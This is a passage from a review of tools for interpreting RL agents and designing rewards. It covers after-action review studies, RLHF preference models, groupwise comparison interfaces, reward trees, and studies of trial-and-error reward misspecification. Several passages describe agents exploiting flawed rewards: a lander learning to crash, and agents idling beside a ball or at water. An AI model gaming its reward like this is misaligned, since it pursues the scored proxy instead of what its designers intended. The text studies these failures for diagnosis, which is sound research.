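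ASQ-IT has the most useful evidence among the recent tools because its user studies compared it with static summaries, which show everyone the same selection of clips. People without expert knowledge could use ASQ-IT, and it did better than the summaries on debugging tasks. But users still need some idea of what to ask for.

*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes REACT, a method that alters the agent's starting state and uses an evolutionary search to find runs that differ from one another. This can expose odd behaviour that never appears from the usual start, although some of the altered starts may never occur in practice. The tests used grid worlds and a simulated robot arm.

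*ORCAID* (2026) describes a policy as a set of regions, each with a linear formula for the action. The user can pose a simulated robot by hand, and the display shows the region that pose falls in and its formula. This restores some of the readability of the foresters' coefficients. However, the formulas come from ORCAID's model, not the original network, so a designer should check that the network takes the same action in that pose.

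### Asking people to predict and explain

After-action review is a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s to assess soldiers' training exercises. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted it for judging artificial agents in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. After learning about the task and the agent's objective, the assessor repeats four steps: say what should happen next, watch and describe what happened, explain why, and suggest what the agent should change. In two qualitative studies, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts.

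In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then tested the process in a controlled experiment. They recruited 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI, and randomly assigned who would use the process. Everyone watched an agent lose a game built on StarCraft II and saw the same tree diagram of the moves it considered and the futures it predicted. The tree contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow.

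| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found, with partial credit) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (credit for bugs found, relative to reports) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who used the process found nearly three times as many bugs as those who didn't. Their precision was also higher, so the gain didn't come just from reporting more. Khanna and colleagues write that these people were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. If 10% of one group and 40% of another find a bug, the odds ratio is 6, although the second group is only four times as likely to find it.

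It is less clear which part of the process helped. Both groups predicted the agent's moves, so the benefit can't come from prediction alone. The group using the process also explained the agent's choices, suggested changes, worked through the diagram one row at a time and could label each problem. They also spent more time on the task, which may account for some of the gain.

The ten bugs were errors in the agent's predictions of future states and of who would win. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a structured routine helps people find faults in an agent's reasoning. But it didn't test whether the routine helps them notice a bad reward, because an agent could predict the game perfectly and still pursue the wrong objective.

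### Plausible explanations that may be wrong

Even with the process, most reports didn't count as finding a listed bug. Not all of these were mistakes, because the researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, and repeated reports of the same bug lowered the precision score. Still, participants with a detailed diagram gave many explanations of what was wrong but identified less than a quarter of the known bugs.

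A wrong explanation of an agent's behaviour can be hard to notice because it may fit everything the tool displays. One expert using VISITOR concluded that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was stuck in a corner because there was no immediate reward nearby. The agent might also get stuck because its network fails to distinguish the corner from another part of the maze. If the first explanation is right, placing a reward near the corner should draw the agent out. The activation layer could support the second by showing the two places close together, but only a change to the game or the network would confirm it.

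Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extend after-action review to whole games in *Why did my AI agent lose?* In their usage scenario, an imagined analyst sees an agent strengthen its top lane just as the enemy masses troops in the bottom one. She first guesses the agent is trying to win at the top before it loses at the bottom. After reading the agent's predictions, she decides it underestimated the threat and recommends more training on similar situations.

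Jane's second explanation is better supported, but she never checks whether the purchase caused the defeat. She could restart the game many times from that decision, make the agent buy troops for the bottom lane instead, and count the wins. If the agent lost just as often, the extra training she recommends would address the wrong problem.

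## Rewards learned from human comparisons, and how to read them

Weight sliders and behaviour maps need reward components that someone has already written down. Nobody has a good formula for a double backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such judgements. A program fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of short clips, then trains a policy to maximise the predicted rewards. People then compare clips from the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

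### How choices become rewards

Programs usually connect rewards with choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to the steps of clip A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The Boltzmann user in the tests of Interactive Reward Tuning followed the same rule, which here has two options and β = 1. Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model by minimising the sum of −log P over those choices.

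Suppose the model assigns a total reward of 2 to a clip of the football agent touching the ball and 1 to a clip of it scoring. The predicted probability that the designer prefers the touching clip is e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. The designer picks the scoring clip, so the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. If the program adjusts the two totals directly, with a step size of 0.5, the touching clip's total falls to 1.63 and the scoring clip's rises to 1.37. The predicted probability drops to 0.57. After one more choice of the same kind, the scoring clip has the higher total.

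If eight people out of ten prefer the goal, the best-fitting reward gap between the clips is log(8/2) ≈ 1.39. If all ten prefer it, a larger gap always fits better, so the program has to limit the gap.

Comparisons determine only the differences in total reward between clips. Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the predicted choice between two equally long clips unchanged, but it can change the optimal policy. On the dry floor with a touch bonus of 0.80, going for goal is worth 9 and touching forever is worth 8. With an extra 0.13 per step until the run ends, going for goal is worth 9.25 and touching forever is worth 9.30. Giving every run the same length removes this problem.

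In MDPvis, a designer who thinks the reward for touching the ball is too high can lower one number. With a learned reward, the designer has to find a pair of clips where one shows touching and the other shows something better, then choose the better one. The designer still doesn't control how that choice changes the reward. Training might lower the reward for touching, for standing still, or for being in the part of the pitch where the agent stood. The designer also can't correct a fault that doesn't appear in any of the clips.

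The formula also assumes that people judge clips by their total reward. A designer may prefer a clip of the agent setting off for the goal because of where the move leads, even though the move itself earns no reward. The reward model can fit that choice only by assigning reward to the move. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether rewording the question improves the learned reward. Emphasising the change in expected return improved the reward learned under a model based on that quantity, but emphasising regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best possible, brought no consistent improvement.

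People may also care about what the task's official reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the interface showed five volunteers each clip's true return as a tiebreaker for ambiguous pairs. Most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return in such pairs, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is common, a model that fits people's choices perfectly will favour graceful movement over effective movement.

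### Judging groups instead of pairs

Teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 pairwise comparisons, according to Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their interface lets people choose and compare whole groups of behaviours.

The program uses dynamic time warping to measure how similar the behaviours are, then builds a hierarchy by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. The interface draws this hierarchy as a set of rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one behaviour, and segments further out are progressively larger groups. Clicking an outer segment selects the whole group, and clicking an innermost one adds or removes a single behaviour. The videos of two selected groups appear side by side, and the user can move or delete clips before saying which group is closer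 to the goal.

Shi and colleagues' simulated test of Interactive Reward Tuning assumed that neighbours on a map are about equally good. Kompatscher and colleagues checked this assumption in ten cases where they knew the true reward. Groups from the hierarchy had more uniform rewards than clusters on a t-SNE map. This is a good reason to prefer the rings, although individual groups can still have mixed rewards.

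When a person compares a group of m behaviours with a group of n, the program turns the judgement into max(m, n) training pairs, with every behaviour in at least one pair. Groups of eight and five produce eight pairs instead of the 40 possible combinations. The researchers also tried training on every combination, but the policies often got stuck in local optima.

Grey lines across the middle of the rings suggest what to compare next. The program trains three reward models from different starting points and looks for behaviours on which they disagree. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score of a suggested comparison is

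s = v_between / (r × v_within).

Here v_between is the models' average disagreement about pairs with one behaviour from each group, v_within is their disagreement about pairs from the same group, and r is the larger group's size divided by the smaller one's. If v_between is 0.8 and v_within is 0.2, two groups of equal size score 4, while groups of six and three score 2. Coloured lines show the comparisons the user has made. The interface hides the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the user.

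The variety of comparisons matters as much as their number. If a user only says that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. To get it to walk, the user also has to make less obvious comparisons, such as preferring crawling forward to lying still.

The researchers taught the walker to do the splits with 616 preferences in 40 minutes. Shi and colleagues had needed four hand-written reward components for the same task. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences, given in 34 minutes. The method can therefore work without a formula, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves and didn't repeat the tasks with pairwise comparison.

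### What the 60% measures

In *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) announced the work as a 60% improvement to a popular method for fine-tuning AI models. That figure is based on ten people and one simulated robot.

All ten participants had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, and each trained Hopper once with each interface. The researchers told them to prefer movement to the right and to use height to break ties. Each session had seven three-minute rounds of feedback, with retraining after each round. The final policies earned an average true reward of 1,043 with the group interface and 648 with pairwise comparison, a gain of about 61%. The 60% therefore describes how well one robot hopped after 21 minutes of feedback, not how accurately the reward models captured what people wanted or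 whether anyone noticed a faulty reward.

Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. The group interface produced the better policy for seven of the ten people, and a result at least that favourable would occur about 17% of the time if the interfaces were equally good. FCAI mentions the limited number of participants, but its article describes the gain as "up to 60%", although 60% was the average.

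Participants supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the group interface than with pairwise comparison. Judged against the true reward, 10.8% of the group interface's preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairwise comparison. However, one group judgement creates several preferences, so participants didn't necessarily make more judgements. They also found the group interface harder to use, and the person whose policy scored highest called it "more cognitively demanding".

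The paper's abstract reports a different gain, 69.34%, from simulated users in six tasks. This is the gain of interactive groups over pairwise comparison, after the researchers rescaled the returns so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. They also reported that automatically chosen groups beat pairwise comparison by 41.3% and that interactive groups beat automatic ones by 28.04%. Because 28.04 is exactly the difference between the other two figures, the three can't all be ordinary percentage gains. In the original units, the interactive method earned about 1% more than pairwise comparison in Mountain Car and more than six times as much with the walker.

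The simulated interactive user also chose groups by their true average returns, which a person would have to estimate from videos. When every method received the same number of preferences, the interactive method's lead over pairwise comparison was no longer statistically significant, and automatically chosen groups did worse than pairs. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from each judgement producing more training pairs.

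### When a group contains good and bad behaviour

Suppose one group has behaviours worth 9, 9 and 2, and another has behaviours worth 5, 4 and 3. A user who compares averages prefers the first group. If the program applies this preference to all nine possible pairs, it labels three wrongly, because the behaviour worth 2 is worse than everything in the other group. If it makes only three pairs, using each behaviour once, it labels one wrongly, so the error rate is a third either way. Sampling fewer pairs limits how much one bad judgement can influence the reward model, but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

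These errors can do more harm than random mistakes because they all concern the same behaviour. If most walkers in a group do the splits but one falls over, each wrong pair trains the reward model to rate the fall above a mediocre attempt. The user can prevent this by removing the fallen walker before judging, but only if they notice it. If the groups overlap too much, the user should skip the comparison, as Kompatscher and colleagues' simulated users did.

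An earlier system was more exposed to this problem. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022), the user draws around clusters of single states on a t-SNE map and ranks the clusters. The program then treats every pair of states from different clusters as a comparison, so ranking four clusters of 20 states once yields 2,400 comparisons.

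Even with some wrong labels, the ranking saved a lot of time in simulation. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, it matched the best result of pairwise comparison in 1,330 seconds instead of 3,345. In HalfCheetah, it took 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489. The result is more impressive because the simulated users of the pairwise method never made a mistake. But they compared single states rather than clips, which made pairwise comparison less informative than usual, since a still picture can't show whether a walker is getting up or falling down. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking with a real person in two tasks, and the results were similar to or better than those in simulation.

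### Other kinds of feedback and better-informed labels

A person who sees a flawed run may know exactly what the robot should have done, and a choice between two clips is a poor way to express that. RLHF-Blender, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, present as a platform for experiments with people, accepts five kinds of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, worked out how to train a reward model on each:

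| Feedback | What the person does | How the program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores a run | Trains the model to predict the score |
| Comparison | Puts runs in order | Applies the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Correction | Improves part of a flawed run | Treats the new version as preferred to the old one |
| Demonstration | Shows how to do the task | Treats it as preferred to random behaviour |
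| Description | Judges a set of features, such as a type of state | Trains the model to predict that value |

The 2025 work added a sixth kind of feedback, in which the person compares two descriptions, and tested all six kinds in ten simulated tasks. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results. Because the feedback was simulated, these results are only weak evidence of how well feedback from people would work. The program grouped similar states and actions and used each group's average true reward as a "description". A person who could supply 10,000 such averages would have little need to learn a reward from feedback.

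People may also make better pairwise choices if they see more of what happened in each run. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans, and found that they overlooked details and changed their criteria along the way. The interface marks moments such as collisions, charts the feature on which each run is most unusual, and begins with pairs that cover a wide range of behaviour. It also occasionally repeats a pair, then displays praise if the person's answers are consistent or a suggestion to rest if they aren't.

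In the evaluation, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface with two videos. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. The FARPLS group gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated pairs, compared with 79% for the plain group, but took 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350. In the plain group, 18 of the 21 people never considered power use, and 14 never considered contact force. The plain group was not significantly less confident, so asking labellers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

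The higher consistency is a benefit, but a person can be consistently wrong. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the labels, so it is unknown whether the extra time was worthwhile. The effect of the charts also can't be separated from that of the ordering or the praise. Highlighting a feature may also lead people to give it more importance than they otherwise would. The group interface avoids this kind of influence by hiding its predictions.

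### A reward as a tree of conditions

A designer can't read a neural reward model, however good the labels are. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) replaces it with a tree of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is within a certain distance of the goal. Each path through the tree leads to a region of states and actions with a fixed reward per step.

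The program first estimates a total score for each run from the comparisons, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't know which steps earned the score, so it spreads the score evenly over the run. For runs of T steps, the reward of region x is then

r_x = Σ N_xi (μ_i / T) / Σ N_xi,

where μ_i is the score of run i and N_xi is the number of its steps spent in the region. Suppose T is 200. One run scores 100 and spends 150 steps in the region, while another scores −20 and spends 50 steps there. The region's reward is (150 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.1)/200 = 0.35 per step. The program splits regions where doing so fits the scores better, then prunes the tree, with a penalty for size.

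In LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land gently, the first reward tree failed and a second attempt corrected the problem. In the first attempt, one person compared runs while the agent was training, and the program stopped updating the reward after 100 episodes. The agent kept doing well by the learned reward, but its true score fell. A plot of the tree's regions showed that the reward was high close to the ground whatever the craft's speed, so the agent had learned to crash.

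In a second attempt, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of comparisons over a longer part of the training, so the person could respond to the agent's newer behaviour. The new tree split on vertical velocity at −0.55. Slow descents earned a positive reward and faster ones a negative reward, and the agent landed softly. Its true score nearly matched that of an agent trained on the original reward.

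This example covers one person, with one run before the change and one after, so luck may have played a part. The first warning came from the true score, which a designer in a real project wouldn't have. But the crashes were visible on screen, and the designer could check the specific explanation in the tree. The correction was still made through new comparisons. In principle, a designer could have added the velocity test to the first tree by hand, but the researchers don't report trying this.

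### Shares of a reward, and runs that would score differently

A tree also makes it possible to divide a score into parts. In RoboCar, a simulated car has to drive to a goal, and 62 people supplied the preferences. In the resulting tree, distance is the distance to the goal, offset is the car's vertical position on the map relative to its start, and a bearing of 0 radians means that the car faces the goal:

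| Distance | Offset | Bearing | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.16 | Any | Any | 0.613 |
| 1.16 to 5.84 | Any | Any | 0.047 |
| 5.84 or more | 1.68 or more | Any | −0.565 |
| 5.84 or more | Below −1.64 | Any | −0.458 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | 2.18 or more | 0.254 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −0.676 to 2.18 | −0.050 |
| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | −2.15 to −0.676 | −0.410 |
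| 5.84 or more | −1.64 to 1.68 | Below −2.15 | 0.149 |

The top two rows make sense, but the others penalise leaving a narrow corridor and reward facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right and drove straight ahead in most of the recorded successes, so the program wrongly counted staying in the corridor as part of the reason those runs succeeded.

In one late episode, the car spent 104 steps at the goal and earned a total reward of about 63. In another, it spent all 200 steps facing away from a distant goal and earned about 51. The totals look similar, but the shares show that the car earned them in different ways. Bewley and Lecue diagnosed this fault but don't report correcting it.

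Reward decomposition applies the same idea to future rewards. It splits the value of an action into one part for each component,

Q(s, a) = Q1(s, a) + Q2(s, a) + … + Qd(s, a),

where every part assumes that the agent follows the same policy afterwards. On the dry floor with a touch bonus of 0.88, setting off for the goal is worth 0 from touches and 9 from the goal. Touching once and then setting off is worth 0.88 from touches and 8.1 from the goal, or 8.98 altogether. The designer can see that the touch gains 0.88 and the delay costs 0.90, so a slightly larger bonus would change the decision.

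Maximising each part of the reward separately would give a misleading answer. After the first touch, the best policy for touches never leaves the ball, while the best policy for goals leaves it immediately. Their values, 8.8 and 8.1, add up to 16.9, a total no agent can achieve.

A counterfactual trajectory is an altered run that shows what change in behaviour would have changed the score. The program looks for the run τ′ that differs least from the original run τ but scores at least Δ more:

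minimise d(τ, τ′), subject to R(τ′) ≥ R(τ) + Δ.

For example, a RoboCar that stays far from the goal, inside the corridor, with a bearing of 2.1 earns a reward of −0.050 per step. Turning it slightly further away from the goal, to a bearing of 2.2, raises the reward to 0.254 per step, or by about 61 over 200 steps. No sensible designer would want that turn to matter, so the example exposes the fault without anyone having to read the tree, which makes the method attractive for neural reward models too. The program should change the actions and simulate the run again, because editing the states directly could produce a run that the car can't drive. One counterfactual also reveals only what matters near one run, so it may miss other faults.

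For language models, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds the reward from scores for concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, so a designer can read the reward's parts without using a tree. People have to label some answers for each concept, and the program selects the labels it estimates will be most informative.

### Evidence from people

Human studies in this area mostly test whether people can teach a reward, not whether they can understand the reward the program learned. In *CRED* (2026), which uses counterfactual reasoning to choose informative comparisons, 25 people taught a robot a tabletop task. The median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. This is strong evidence that better questions help the robot learn the intended reward, at least when researchers tell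 people which reward to teach. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) explains to people why the robot is asking a question, which may help them answer it but doesn't show them the reward the robot has learned.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a study of the trajectory alignment coefficient, provides the closest evidence on understanding. In that study, 64% of participants least liked the version that showed only the reward function. This result measures preference, and people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Bewley and Lecue interpreted their trees themselves and don't report testing whether anyone else could find the same faults. A direct test would give people a learned reward with a planted fault, provide an explanation to half of them, and ask everyone to predict which of two new runs scores higher.

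### Readable policies shaped by preferences

Designers can also make policies readable and ask people which they prefer. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collect these preferences during training, whereas earlier methods collected them only afterward. An evolutionary algorithm produces new policies by varying existing ones. The program describes each policy by a few meaningful attributes, which can include how intuitive it is or how easily a person could intervene. The user compares policies, and the program estimates which attributes matter to that user and uses the estimate to guide the next generation of policies.

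The program doesn't show policies that are worse than another policy on every attribute. If one policy earns 90 with five rules and another earns 80 with nine, asking the user which is better would give the program almost no information. Leaving out the worse policy saves a question, but it can also hide a policy that is better in a way the list of attributes doesn't include. For example, the nine-rule policy might be the only one that drives gently, and if gentleness isn't on the list, the user will never see that policy.

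In two simulated environments, the method matched preferences better than the alternatives and needed fewer questions. However, the preferences were synthetic, supplied by a program instead of people judging readability. It is still unknown whether a person would find the resulting policies easier to follow, or notice sooner that one of them pursues the wrong goal.

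## Errors in trial-and-error reward design, and a score that detects them

Most reward designers train, watch and edit by trial and error. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. The eight teams that explained how they had designed their reward had all written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or components until the agent drove well enough. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its learning problem: the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. In the football example, changing the discount factor alone can make a scoring agent stand by the ball instead, so readers of the other nine papers couldn't reliably work out what the published rewards encourage.

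Knox and colleagues compared the return for a car that stays parked with the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten finished rewards, and seven of those nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. In a weighted sum, this happens when the reward for progress over half the journey is larger than the penalty for the collision.

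The other two failed a stricter test, which finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Suppose a completed 10 km journey returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and crashing halfway returns −50. Driving breaks even at five completed journeys per crash, or one crash every 55 km. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving has at least as high an expected return as staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

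Designers who tune rewards by trial and error have a reason to keep the collision penalty low. If the penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked and so get no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. At least 13 of the 19 publications used it, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane. Eight of the ten papers examined in detail used shaping, and none of the eight described it separately from the true reward. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task requires.

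### Food, water and 5,196 rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then studied the consequences in a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A run lasts 200 steps, and the measure of success is the number of steps without hunger.

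The designer writes the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The success measure is one such reward, giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Other choices of the four numbers can help an agent learn faster, for instance by rewarding it for quenching its thirst.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, each a set of four numbers. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. They ranked the reward functions by the total number of steps without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by practitioners.

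They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare two rankings. Without ties, this is the number of pairs of items ordered the same way in both rankings, minus the number ordered in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| What differed between the two rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor: 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
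| Discount factor: 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor: 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate: 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm: PPO or A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm: the other five pairings | −0.08 to 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.07, only about 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards keep their order, compared with 50 by chance. One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repetitions, agents trained with this function averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

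Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, a term from statistics for a model that fits the data it was built from well but fits new data badly. A reward is overfitted if it beats another reward in the settings where the designer tested it but loses to it across a wider range of settings.

Random variation between training runs probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since each score averages only ten runs. In the most extreme case among the algorithms, one reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 new runs of each, the gap shrank but was still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. The scores also depend on how quickly an agent learns, so a reward can rank low even though its optimal policy is correct. The correlations therefore show that a reward's usefulness depends on the learning algorithm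 and its settings, but not how many of the rewards were misspecified.

### What thirty practitioners submitted

In the second part of the study, Booth and colleagues tested misspecification directly by giving 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. All had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning, though most were students, 17 of them doctoral. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

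The researchers used value iteration to find the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as the policy for the true measure did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Although a reward in this task was just four numbers, more than half of the participants had submitted a misspecified one.

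Most participants (83%) had chosen their numbers by asking how good each state looked. Two of the submissions were:

| State | Success measure | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst was better than satisfying hunger. This ranking sounds reasonable, but under the participant's rewards the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 at nearly every step, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step. The same kind of mistake led the football agent to vibrate beside the ball. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

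Participant 23's reward works when food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent walks from the water toward the food, turns back if it becomes thirsty, and otherwise eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty and returns. If the food is three steps away, the agent reaches it in 73% of attempts and earns about 0.67 per step, counting the failed trips. If the food is nine steps away, it succeeds in only 39% of attempts and earns about 0.41 per step. Staying at the water earns between 0.45 and 0.5 per step in both layouts, so it is worse than seeking food in the first layout but better in the second. The submitted reward gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, although the participant remarked during the session that a positive reward for this state "is not the way to go".

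Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn from the success measure alone. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and many abandoned a good one. For example, when the researchers trained DDQN on two of Participant 20's rewards, the agent went about 28 steps per run without hunger with one the participant had abandoned, and about 0.2 with the one submitted.

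Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards, but this figure is less reliable than the one for misspecification. They counted a participant if any earlier reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps over 5,000 training runs, with any of three algorithms. That margin averages four steps per 200-step run, and a participant with four rewards had nine chances to reach it (three earlier rewards, each tested with three algorithms). They also excluded the algorithm the participant had used, so they didn't check whether the submitted reward was better in the setting for which the participant had chosen it.

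### How faster editing could help or harm

Suppose a tool shows the optimal policy immediately after every edit, but only for adjacent corners. Of the 25 submitted rewards that work in that layout, 11 fail when the corners are opposite, and the designer couldn't tell them from the other 14 by looking at the screen. Editing faster doesn't solve this, and it could make it worse if the designer keeps adjusting the reward to improve a score in one layout, because each attempt is another chance to find a reward that suits that layout by accident. The participants had time for about four rewards in an hour, while someone with a slider could try that many in a few seconds.

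A designer can also overfit a reward to the quirks of a fast tool. For example, a reward tuned on a weight-conditioned policy may produce a different agent after full training. Knox and colleagues suspect a similar problem with slow training, since designers probably train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched while tuning.

But the designer can also use the extra speed to vary the setting. Hungry-Thirsty has only 12 possible layouts, and value iteration can solve all of them after every edit. A display with 12 small grids would have shown Participant 23's agent staying at the water in some of them. For larger problems, assisted robust reward design automatically searches for revealing situations. The designer could also set aside a few layouts and algorithms for a final test, as statisticians do with test data. Booth and colleagues didn't vary the speed of the cycle, so whether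 faster tools increase or reduce overfitting in practice is an open question.

### Scoring a reward without training an agent

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes checking a reward before any training. A person ranks some trajectories from best to worst, a program ranks the same trajectories by their return, and the trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. It is Kendall's correlation with a correction for ties:

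σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In the paper's example of the car that might crash, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A risky drive has a 90% chance of ending like the safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Ranked by return, the order is safe drive, risky drive, parked, crash. A sensible person would rather stay parked than take the risky drive. The two rankings therefore agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

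A designer can now raise the penalty for crashing and watch the score:

| Return of a crash | Expected return of the risky drive | Score | Crash risk at which driving only equals staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 | 17% |
| −90 | 0 | 0.91 | 10% |
| −100 | −1 | 1.00 | 9% |
| −1,000 | −91 | 1.00 | 1% |

The score rises to 1 at a crash return of −100 and stays there. Yet at that value, the reward still favours driving with an 8% risk of a crash over staying parked. The score doesn't detect this because nobody ranked a drive with that risk. If a designer suspects the problem and adds such a drive to the ranking, the score will drop.

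The score also gives every pair of trajectories the same weight. Reversing the best two of four ordinary trajectories lowers the score as much as reversing the worst two, but an error among the best trajectories is much more likely to change the optimal policy.

Safe forms of shaping don't change the score, provided the person compares trajectories that start in the same state. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, every term except the first cancels, so the return changes by −Φ(s0), where s0 is the starting state. The returns of trajectories with the same start all change by the same amount, so those trajectories keep their order, but trajectories with different starts can change order. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the score either.

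Computing the score doesn't require training an agent, so a designer who uses it can't overfit the reward to a learning algorithm. The designer can still overfit the reward to the ranked trajectories, so the researchers recommend a varied set, for example from partly trained agents. In Hungry-Thirsty, they scored 54 rewards on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. The average correlation with the scores from the large set was 0.83 for sets of 12 trajectories and 0.93 for sets of 25. Twelve may therefore be enough for a rough comparison, at least in a task this small. But these correlations can't show whether all 1,200 trajectories lack some kind of behaviour.

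### Choosing between two rewards

The researchers tested the score on 11 practitioners. Each person watched videos of 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories, ranked from best to worst, and then chose between two rewards at a time. Everyone made four choices under each of the three conditions. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reward led to better agents. Participants also rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

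| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The same, with each reward's score | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the score, six of the 11 people did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. People also took about half as long with the score, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and doesn't include the time needed to rank the trajectories. The plot, which drew lines between the person's ranking and the reward's, added little to accuracy. One participant valued it for showing which trajectories the reward misplaced, which a designer needs to know to repair a reward.

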